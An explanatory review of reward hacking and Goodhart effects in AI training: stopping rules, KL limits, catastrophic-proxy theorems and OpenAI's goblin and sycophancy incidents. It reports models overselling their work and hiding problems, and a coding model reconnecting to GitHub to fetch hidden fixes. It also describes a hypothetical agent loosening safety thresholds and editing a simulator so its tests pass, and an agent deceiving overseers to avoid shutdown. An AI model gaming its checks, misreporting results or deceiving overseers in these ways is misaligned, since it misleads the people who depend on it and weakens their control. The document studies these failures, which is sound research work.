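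The argument doesn't really depend on fitness-seeking. Mallen acknowledges that AI could do worse on hard-to-check work simply because it got little useful feedback on such work in training. Developers would then get the same hollow research from a system with no real motives.

Mallen builds partly on the experience of his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, described in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). Greenblatt worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and found that they often oversold their work and downplayed problems, especially on large tasks that were hard to check. He suspects that training rewarded a jumble of habits that make work look successful, and he doesn't think the models had coherent misaligned goals. These are one researcher's impressions from unusually demanding use. He thinks the faults currently affect safety work only modestly worse than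 capability work. He gave about a 70% chance that companies would greatly reduce these specific faults within a year, but he thought similar ones would very likely persist in the kind of work Mallen worries about, where experts often disagree and checking is about as hard as doing the work.

Mallen's conclusion also depends on how much developers rely on AI for safety. If they plan to have AI do most of the safety research, he considers poor work fairly clearly catastrophic. If they plan to slow AI development and do the research themselves, poor AI work could even help by buying time, provided it doesn't damage society's general understanding too much. His most direct remedy is to improve the rewards for safety research, particularly late in training. Fitness-seekers should adapt quickly to better rewards. But developers can only reward good safety research if they can recognize it, so the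 remedy is weakest for research whose quality is hard to judge, which is where they need it most.

### What each step depends on

Put together, these accounts describe a sequence in which optimization alone is enough for the early steps but not for the later ones.

| Step | What it requires besides optimization |
|---|---|
| The system finds ways to improve a measure without serving the goal | Nothing |
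| It finds ways around the improved measure | Further training or search after each patch |
| People keep using it although they have seen it fail | Competition, or a deployer who profits from the fault |
| People can no longer judge the corrections | Delegation of the corrections, in systems too complex for people to follow |
| Safety research falls behind capability research | Delegation of research to AI |
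| People can't do without the systems | Delegation for long enough that human skills disappear |
| AI attacks sensors or resists correction | Capability to plan against its overseers |

Only the last step requires strategic AI. The others still require systems more capable than a model that answers isolated questions, since nobody would delegate an economy or a research programme to a system that couldn't do the work. Several steps also depend on choices that people could make differently. For example, two countries could agree to slow down together, and a hospital could keep training doctors it doesn't currently need.

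If the sequence stops before the last step, the result may be hard to reverse but not catastrophic. Clarke lists outcomes ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which AI pursues proxies that people corrected well enough along the way. In one outcome between these, people are free of disease but spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds. In another, the world is better than today's, but human values are only one influence among many. Clarke thinks Christiano had this last outcome in mind and sees no clear reason to consider it the most likely. A world better than today's would be a loss compared with what humanity might have achieved, but it wouldn't be far worse than never having deployed AI.

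Mallen also describes a more direct path to catastrophe, in which bad safety research can leave people unprepared for whatever AI comes next. He says in many cases the final harm would come from AI acting on motives other than fitness-seeking. In those cases, strategic AI would cause the catastrophe, but it would succeed because earlier systems, which had no plans to cause one, had produced safety work that only looked sound.

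## When early stopping works and what it needs to know

Early stopping would prevent the first step towards lasting harm by ending training before a system learns to raise its score at the expense of the goal. The proxy reward can't show when to stop, so a developer needs either a second signal that tracks the true reward and doesn't share the proxy's errors, or a known limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

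### A second signal

In an experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a model against flawed verifiers, which are automatic checkers of its work, while an exact verifier scored every attempt without influencing the training. After 150 steps against one flawed verifier, the model scored 0.940 on held-out problems by that verifier's standard, which alone would have given no reason to stop training. But its exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

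The harm came from a verifier that gave too much credit for something the model was able to do. Another imperfect verifier ended up scoring the model's work too low, and training against it still raised the exact score, to 0.875 in one run and 0.840 in another.

When the researchers trained on the exact verifier instead, the exact score rose to an average of 0.871. A developer with such a verifier would train on it and have little use for early stopping. Early stopping is most useful when people can measure the true reward occasionally but not often enough to train on it, for example when experts can review a few hundred answers a week.

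The second signal also has to be independent of the proxy. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model learning to write code in Dafny, a language that lets a computer prove that a program meets its specification. The model's reward on validation problems peaked at 0.581 at step 430. After that, it kept improving on the training problems but not on the validation problems. The paper calls this a sign of over-optimization. But the same verifier scored both sets, so the gap is evidence of overfitting. If the verifier had contained a loophole that worked on every problem, both scores would have risen.

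Some researchers look for warning signs inside the networks, which would avoid the need to measure true reward during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes several methods. One flags answers whose internal representation in the reward model lies far from the usual clusters. Another detects a sharp drop in the strength of the signals in the policy's final layer, and it takes little enough compute to run continuously. These checks are useful, but researchers can confirm that a sign precedes a decline in true reward only in cases where they can measure the decline, so a new kind of failure might not produce the same signs.

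### Why the true reward turns down

The other option is to know something about the proxy's error in advance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains what a developer would need to know and how to use it.

They study simple worlds in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. To get a policy's expected reward, they multiply each frequency by the reward for that state and action and add up the results. This lets them picture a policy as a point in space and a reward function as a direction. The further the point lies in that direction, the higher the policy's expected reward.

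The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, because the rules of the world limit which combinations of frequencies an agent can achieve. The proxy and the true reward are directions with an angle θ between them. If θ is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. As long as θ is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and can't go straight on. To keep raising the proxy, it has to follow the face, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

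For example, a clinic that tries to maximize the number of patients it sees can begin by cutting idle time, which is good for patients too. Once no idle time is left, it can only see more patients by shortening appointments.

Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the same movement brings less proxy reward. This is why true reward is more likely to fall with more optimization and with a larger θ. The proxy here is equally wrong throughout, unlike in Gao and colleagues' explanation for language models. True reward falls because training has used up the changes that improve both rewards.

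### The stopping rule

The developer doesn't know where the true reward points, but may know that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Let φ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the current training path. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the path. The true reward then falls if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently, if cos φ is less than sin θ.

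The developer can measure cos φ, which is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement divided by the highest possible rate. The rule is to stop as soon as this ratio drops below sin θ, where θ is the largest angle by which the proxy could be off. If θ is 10 degrees, training can continue until the proxy is rising at 17% of its maximum rate. If θ is 30 degrees, it has to stop at 50%, and if θ is 60 degrees, it has to stop at 87%.

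If θ is an upper limit on the error, this rule guarantees that training never reaches the stage where the true reward falls. No other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case if the rate of proxy gain only decreases during training. If the rate sometimes increases, training may stop at a worse point, but the true reward still won't fall. However, if the developer sets θ too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

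Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, branching trees and randomly generated worlds of up to 512 states, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

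The loss is large because the rule protects against the worst case. When it stops training, further training would lower the true reward only if the proxy's error lay in the worst possible direction. For most of the other true rewards within θ, more training would still help. In the four fifths of experiments where the true reward never dropped, stopping early could only reduce the true reward achieved. The researchers recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a drop in true reward is essential.

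The researchers could calculate θ because they had created both rewards. A developer would have to estimate it, perhaps from the amount of training data or by asking experts to judge the true reward directly. Expert judgement is itself a second signal, so the two requirements are less separate than they seem. The developer would also have to estimate how often the policy takes each action in each state, which is resource-intensive and imprecise in large environments.

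### How much optimization the data can support

For a reward model trained on comparisons, the size of the dataset gives some idea of how far to trust it. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit that depends on both data and optimization. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL budget in nats, and σ the standard deviation of the true reward. Let p be the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a particular prompt. Roughly, the average gain over the starting policy can't exceed:

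σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

The term with K gives the limit σ√(2K) mentioned earlier. The term with M limits what a policy can learn from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. The best of n draws from a normal distribution grows only as √(log n).

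If the KL budget K is well below log(pM), the developer misses possible improvements. If K is well above log(pM), the extra optimization can't increase true reward any further and may only exploit the proxy's errors. The budget should therefore grow with log M.

When p = 1, every answer is relevant to every prompt. In that case, with 10,000 comparisons, log M is 9.2 and the largest possible gain is about 4.3σ. With 10 million, log M is 16.1 and the largest possible gain is about 5.7σ, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only about a third. In best-of-n sampling, these two budgets correspond to picking the best of about 27,000 and about 27 million answers.

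This is too rough to serve as an exact stopping point. The best strategy the researchers construct needs a budget of only about half of log M when p is 1, so the theory leaves the right budget uncertain by a factor of about two. The budget also depends on p, a stylized quantity that developers would struggle to measure. If only 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt, 10,000 comparisons support a budget of 4.6 nats instead of 9.2. The theorem also assumes that true rewards are normally distributed, and it shows only that the gain stops growing, not that the true reward then falls.

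To test the formula, the researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. A curve based on the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and 95% to 96% when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted about equally well.

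These results support the formula for the peak's height, but they don't show that a developer could find the peak from M alone, because the researchers located each peak using the gold reward. Their search also ended at 8 nats, well short of the 12.6 nats that log M gives for the largest dataset. They selected or reweighted existing answers and left training a policy to future work.

### What developers do instead of stopping

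When developers find a system exploiting its reward, they often remove the exploit and carry on training. For example, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model on real bugs from public software projects and rewarding it for completing the task. The projects' version histories sometimes contained the official fix, so the developers removed the parts that could reveal it.

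This worked until the later stages of training, when the model found other ways to get the fix. It reconnected its local copy of the project to GitHub, the site that hosts the original, or downloaded the history again. The developers didn't want to cut off the network, since the model needed it to install software and read documentation. Instead they blocked any command that combined a link to a project with a term such as "git" or "curl", and told the model why the command had failed. They report that manual inspection showed the cheating was "effectively eliminated" with this blocker, while the exploits continued in a comparison run without it.

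That is good evidence that the patch stopped the exploits the inspectors knew to look for. It is weaker evidence about other exploits, since the inspectors might not recognize a new one, and the rule only catches commands of a particular form. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a stricter fix. After agents had found reference solutions in the version history and online, the developers disabled Git commands and allowed connections only to an approved list of services. An approved list also blocks routes that nobody has thought of, but it prevents some legitimate work.

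With a learned reward model, developers can also keep collecting judgements of the policy's newest answers and retrain the reward model on them, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar answers. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that if the policy and its evaluator learn from each other without outside judgements, they may settle on the same mistakes.

Another approach is to train an agent to do well even under the worst true reward that the proxy could plausibly represent. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over the behaviour of a trusted reference policy. They train the agent to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty for behaving differently from that policy. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy is √(1 − r²)/r, which is 0.48 when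 r is 0.9 and 2.3 when r is 0.4. The agent therefore stays closer to the trusted policy when the proxy is worse.

Liu and colleagues tested this in five benchmark environments, including simulations of traffic and a pandemic. The method gave better worst-case results than an earlier one and remained competitive on the true reward. But r raises the same difficulty as θ, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle, and the researchers know of no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result in each environment. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. They also worry that the method could make agents too cautious. These academic tests don't show that AI companies train their main products this way.

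### Weaker KL penalties

On tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, some developers have weakened or removed the KL penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, omits the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length may have to move far from where it started. *Magistral* (2025) also omits it, reporting that the policy moved a long way even with the penalty and that keeping a copy of the original model for comparison wasn't worth the extra computation. *Euston* (2026), a smaller project on reducing sycophancy in mathematics, keeps the penalty but gives it a weight of only 0.001.

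This practice isn't universal. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), developers commonly add a KL penalty in this kind of training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard objective of the dominant algorithm, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, includes one. It also gives a reason to keep the penalty. When a verifier only passes or fails an answer, many policies can achieve a perfect score, and the penalty favours the one closest to the original model.

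Dropping the penalty is less risky when the reward comes from a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one than when it comes from a learned reward model. The rule doesn't become less accurate when the policy writes something unusual, and DAPO's developers chose such a rule because policies tend to exploit learned reward models. But the rule doesn't check how the model reached its answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores as well as a sound proof. In the Euston project, the answer was either "True" or "False", so a model that guessed would often be right. According to the project's report, the low penalty, which let the policy move further, made it essential to measure the model's general abilities separately.

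### The price of stopping

Stopping early gives up whatever the system would have learned from further training. In the Qwen project, the average number of steps the model took on a task rose from 50 to 130 during training with the blocker, which the developers interpret as a new ability to work on long tasks. The new exploits appeared late in the same kind of training. If the developers had stopped when they saw the exploits, they would have lost some of the improvement, which they kept by patching instead.

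Early stopping is therefore least attractive when further optimization would be most valuable. A developer loses little by ending the run once a chat assistant has nearly stopped improving, but ending it while a coding agent is still learning to do more valuable work gives up a lot and may let competitors who continue get ahead. Patches avoid most of that loss, but they only deal with known exploits, while stopping early also limits exploits that nobody has found yet.

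Developers have little reason to want that extra protection if they consider only average quality. Going to twice the KL of the peak loses 8% to 17% of the gain on the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted. The cautious rule that Karwowski and colleagues tested lost 10% to 44% of the reward. The settings are too different for a precise comparison, but on these averages alone, a developer could reasonably prefer to train slightly too long. The case for stopping early is much stronger if going too far can do damage that outweighs all the gains, for instance because the proxy sometimes makes enormous errors.

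## How bad the outcome can get if a proxy is optimized without limit

The true reward falls without limit on the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, but their experiments ended long before they could test this. Other researchers have built mathematical models of a system that optimizes its proxy as far as it can. Whether the true reward has a lower limit in these models depends on the researchers' assumptions about the proxy's errors and how much people have to lose.

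### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which people value, and a proxy that rewards only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it, use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards, and score better.

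Their example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. The example represents limited attention and screen space by capping the sum of the four values' squares at 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and the total falls to 14.1, which is less than at the start.

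The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns cases where the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires two conditions. First, for any level of true reward, however low, a large enough change in any direction must either be impossible or push true reward below that level. This is roughly what mathematicians call compactness. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

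Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the true reward is x + y. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. If beauty can't fall below zero, a system that optimizes the proxy ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at zero. If beauty can fall to −100, the system lowers it all the way, because this raises happiness from 4.25 to 4.32. The true reward then falls from 4.25 to about −96.

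Neth objects that the theorem doesn't show that anything people value can fall that far. If beauty can't go below zero, the result depends on the starting point. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, optimizing happiness alone raises the total from 4 to 4.25, so people gain. If both start at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25.

Neth also considers the compactness condition too strict, because it excludes every case in which the true reward has a lowest possible value. Optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's proposed replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its lowest level today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than today's. If so, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. For example, a university department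 that rewards publications might gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance. But if the papers had no significance, no number of them would make its research better than it is now.

Actual Balance is easier to believe than compactness, but it implies only that people end up worse off, not that they lose much. In the example that starts at 3 and 3, they lose 1.75 out of 6. Neth also points out that these results concern the long run and don't establish how soon the harm occurs.

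### Proxies that are almost right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that agree with people about nearly everything, a smaller error than leaving out a whole attribute. In the paper, a proxy is catastrophic if optimizing it more and more strongly, by any method, drives the true reward to its lowest possible level.

In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. People value the best setting at 0.9 and the one that makes the trains crash at 0. A proxy can match people's values for the other three settings but assign the crash a value of 1, so a strong optimizer will choose the crash. With 20 switches, there are about a million settings. A proxy can still be catastrophic if it assigns the wrong value to just one of them, even though it is right about 99.9999% of them.

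Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world that varies continuously, catastrophic proxies exist at every level of accuracy short of perfection. Roughly, they construct such a proxy by adding a narrow spike to the true reward at the worst possible state. A narrower spike is harder to find by testing, but an optimizer without limits will still find it.

A proxy can also include everything people value but weight it wrongly. For example, an AI system that runs a restaurant might optimize for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the number of meals has too much weight, the system could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more.

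These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say their spike is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a mistake that seems more likely in practice, in which the proxy slightly rewards something useful only as a means. In the paper's main example, an agent that reaches its final goal must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. It can also stay at an intermediate goal and collect a twentieth of the final goal's reward at every step. If it could reach the final goal once every 1,000 steps, staying at the intermediate goal would earn about 50 times as much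 on average, so the agent would never go on to what people wanted. Developers could easily make this mistake, since people often approve of useful steps as well as final results, but the example doesn't show how often this happens.

### Rare but enormous errors

None of these models includes a limit, such as a KL penalty, on how far a system can move from its starting point. Whether such a penalty helps depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

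Selecting for a high proxy reward also raises the true reward if the true reward and the proxy's errors are independent and both normally distributed. A KL penalty preserves this gain because normal distributions are light-tailed, which makes enormous errors so rare that the penalty for seeking them out exceeds the reward.

Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t² for any t above 1. The chance of an error above a million is then one in a trillion. A policy could give answers with such errors one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 1,000, at a KL of only about 0.02 nats, while its average true reward wouldn't change. If the errors were normally distributed, the same 0.02 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.2 standard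 deviations, by the limit σ√(2K) given earlier.

Cross and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Kwa and others with finding conditions under which "catastrophic Goodhart" is likely in RLHF. "Catastrophic" would be misleading in the example above, because although the proxy reward rises sharply and the developers gain nothing, the policy is still as good on average as before training.

The outcome is worse if the answers with enormous errors are also harmful. If each one lowered the true reward by 10,000 points, a policy that gave them one time in a thousand would lose 10 points on average. Tests on the original policy would almost certainly miss the problem, because the chance of seeing even one such error in a sample of a million answers would be about one in a million.

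A reward with a fixed range, such as a pass-or-fail check, can't produce errors of unlimited size. But the proxy in the railway example also had a fixed range, from 0 to 1, and it still favoured the crash.

### A formal definition of catastrophe

So far, "bad" has meant several things, from a small loss compared with today to the worst possible state. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a common scale with two reference points.

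The baseline value is the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. A system that does worse than this does harm, but the harm could be as minor as a broken vase. To measure how large the harm is, the researchers use a second reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, it comes from a random sequence of states that is independent of people's preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program.

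Let B be the baseline value, O the orthogonal value, and η a number from 0 to 1. A system's performance V is η-catastrophic if:

V ≤ B − η(B − O)

For example, V is 0.5-catastrophic if it lies at least halfway down from the baseline to the orthogonal value. The definition makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value, which the researchers expect in realistic cases.

They illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city and is deciding whether to let an AI system help. The baseline is the city as the player would continue to improve it. An orthogonal course of events might leave a random jumble of blocks or nothing but air, either of which would destroy everything the player had made.

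Marklund and colleagues are concerned with systems that destroy what people value as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The result would differ from the worst possible outcome, which only a malicious system would aim for. If the player is afraid of spiders, the worst outcome might be a city in which every building looks like a giant spider. Marklund and colleagues therefore use a less extreme standard than Cross and colleagues, who reserve the word "catastrophic" for the worst possible level.

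In a simpler example, the world is a 48-by-48 grid with a best and a worst location, and people gradually move towards the best one. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from later progress. The orthogonal value is zero, so a system that kept things as they are but stopped all further progress would move the value 47% of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value.

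The definition doesn't separately require that the harm be irreversible. But it adds up value over the whole future, giving later years less weight, so damage that people soon repair has little effect on the total.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In their earlier paper on consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of the actions that produce them, the same three researchers ask how much a developer would have to tell a highly capable system to keep it safe. In one example, a coding agent has to reduce power outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Developers could forbid any one of these tricks after seeing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

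The researchers' first theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about the true reward. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses whatever behaviour maximizes the expected proxy reward. The minimum depends on three quantities:

- **The safety threshold, s:** the average true reward that people require.
- **The reference value, q:** roughly what the same agent would achieve if its objective contained no information about what people want, plus an allowance for variation.
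- **Attainability, p:** the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain.

The proxy must then contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × [s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because picking one out takes more information. The factor 1/p is there because most of the outcomes picked out this way will turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify alternatives. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, it has to identify about a million outcomes.

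Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the reference value is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million. The part in brackets is then 2.33 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is roughly the size of a short novel in plain text.

A person who picks the better of two answers provides at most one bit, so supplying this much information would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. The gold-model experiments described earlier used at most 300,000. But developers usually build reward models from language models, which have already learned a lot from human writing about what people want, so a requirement of 0.3 megabytes is not obviously out of reach.

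The researchers suggest the numbers could be far larger, since describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. But the theorem requires only enough information to pick out a safe outcome, which is usually much less than a full description of one. The two amounts are similar only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, as good cities are among random arrangements of Minecraft blocks.

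Attainability has the largest effect on the result. Lowering it from one in a million to one in a billion raises the minimum from 0.3 to about 290 megabytes, while raising it to one in a hundred reduces the minimum to 233 bits, or about 29 bytes. With attainability still at one in a million, lowering the reference value from 0.01 to one in a trillion only raises the minimum to 2.4 megabytes. Nobody has measured these inputs for a real system, so developers can't yet use the theorem to determine whether a particular reward model contains enough information.

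The reference value is also hard to interpret. An early version of the paper judged catastrophe by comparison with a highly competent agent pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues call that definition problematic because it depends on what such an agent would be likely to achieve. They introduced orthogonal value to avoid this.

### Whether similar outcomes are independent

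The theorem assumes that learning how much people value one outcome reveals nothing about how much they value any other. This is unrealistic, because knowing that someone doesn't want a blackout on Monday tells us that they won't want one on Tuesday either.

The researchers reply with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and people value all outcomes in a group equally. Knowing how much people value one group still doesn't help predict how much they value another. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of attaining some outcome in a group. The researchers argue that this may change p very little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

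Their reply depends heavily on that last claim. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes. Human values also have more structure than separate groups allow. For example, a strong preference against killing people rules out bad outcomes of very different kinds. The researchers leave other forms of generalization to future work.

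The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are independent of what is attainable. There is some reason to doubt this too. As Marklund and colleagues mention in their later paper, people want oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there.

### Changing the objective along the way

In these models, the developer chooses the objective once and the system pursues it forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study what happens if people can replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, people include the attributes that matter most to them, given how much of each they already have. In the recommendation example, they could add diversity and well-being once these had fallen so far that further losses would outweigh the gains in revenue.

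In the model, this guarantees improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others, the system doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the system can waste resources, the guarantee no longer holds. It might destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could respond, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

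Neth objects that people would need to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters. If they could do that, they might not need a proxy. A less demanding version requires only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse, and stop optimizing when they get worse. This prevents a long decline but doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since things might get worse from the start. Both versions protect people only if they notice the harm and can still change the system.

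### Stopping short of full optimization

These results also assume that the system optimizes its proxy as far as possible. The paper on consequentialist objectives proves that a weaker optimizer can be useful even when its proxy contains very little information, a result called Goldilocks' Law.

The system in this theorem starts from the behaviour that looks best to someone who knows nothing specific about the environment. It maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that starting behaviour. λ sets the optimization pressure, and when it is zero, the system doesn't change. If λ is very large and the proxy contains too little information, the result is a catastrophe. The theorem guarantees that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some value of λ give a better result than the starting behaviour, as long as some of the behaviours that look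 equally good at the start are actually better than others.

This resembles the rise and fall of the gold reward in the experiments, and the KL term works like the penalty developers use. But the theorem only proves that a good combination exists. It doesn't provide a way to find the right value of λ, and stopping rules have the same problem.

Current AI systems may also be far from full optimization. Developers often stop training early and deploy the model with fixed parameters. The researchers acknowledge that such a model doesn't explicitly optimize an objective during use. It might still behave as if it did, and they leave open under what conditions it would be safe.

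### Great competence without deception

In the theorems on consequentialist objectives, random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. An agent pressing random keys in Minecraft, for example, would hardly damage a city, because destroying one takes many coordinated actions. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that agents trained to maximize a single objective will be more ineffective than dangerous. But it also implies that their expectation becomes less reassuring as agents become more capable.

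None of these proofs requires deception or hidden aims. The recommendation system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model lowers community well-being only because doing so raises the proxy. In principle, a program with no motives could do the same by comparing enough plans and always choosing the one with the highest proxy reward.

The models don't exclude deception either. In the information theorem, the agent chooses from all possible behaviors. If its environment includes people who could switch it off, and being switched off would lower its proxy reward, deceiving them may maximize that reward. An agent that can find the best plan in a complicated world could probably also deceive people, so the theorem is weak evidence about systems that lack strategic capabilities.

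Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fits such systems better. It requires only that a system can raise the attributes in the proxy at the expense of those left out, and a recommendation system could be very good at that without understanding that it has overseers. Whether the system could cause a catastrophe depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall and how much control it has over them, both of which the model assumes rather than derives.

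## Whether people notice when a proxy has come apart from the goal

People can replace a bad proxy, or stop optimizing against it, only once they notice that it has diverged from the goal. OpenAI has publicly described two such faults that people noticed in its products. Faults that everyone missed go unreported, so the evidence on them comes mostly from experiments in which researchers knew the right answers and the evaluators didn't.

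### Goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal used to train "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The signal was meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. OpenAI's researchers later compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the signal tended to give the answers with those words higher scores.

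OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model wrote about goblins more often. OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This made the model even more likely to mention goblins, whether or not the personality was on. The researchers found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

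No evaluation score fell and no training metric jumped. The first clue came from users, who complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to have them included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a bigger rise. A second analysis showed that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

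OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after it first saw the pattern. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, Wired reported on this instruction before OpenAI explained where the goblins came from.

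This fault did little harm, and some users liked it. It was also unusually easy to confirm, because a computer can count the word "goblin", but nobody counted until someone found the word odd. If the reward had favoured slightly overconfident wording instead, the same loop could have spread that wording less noticeably.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

OpenAI reversed an earlier, more serious fault much faster. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

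OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before launch. The update generally did well on fixed sets of questions, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the required tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

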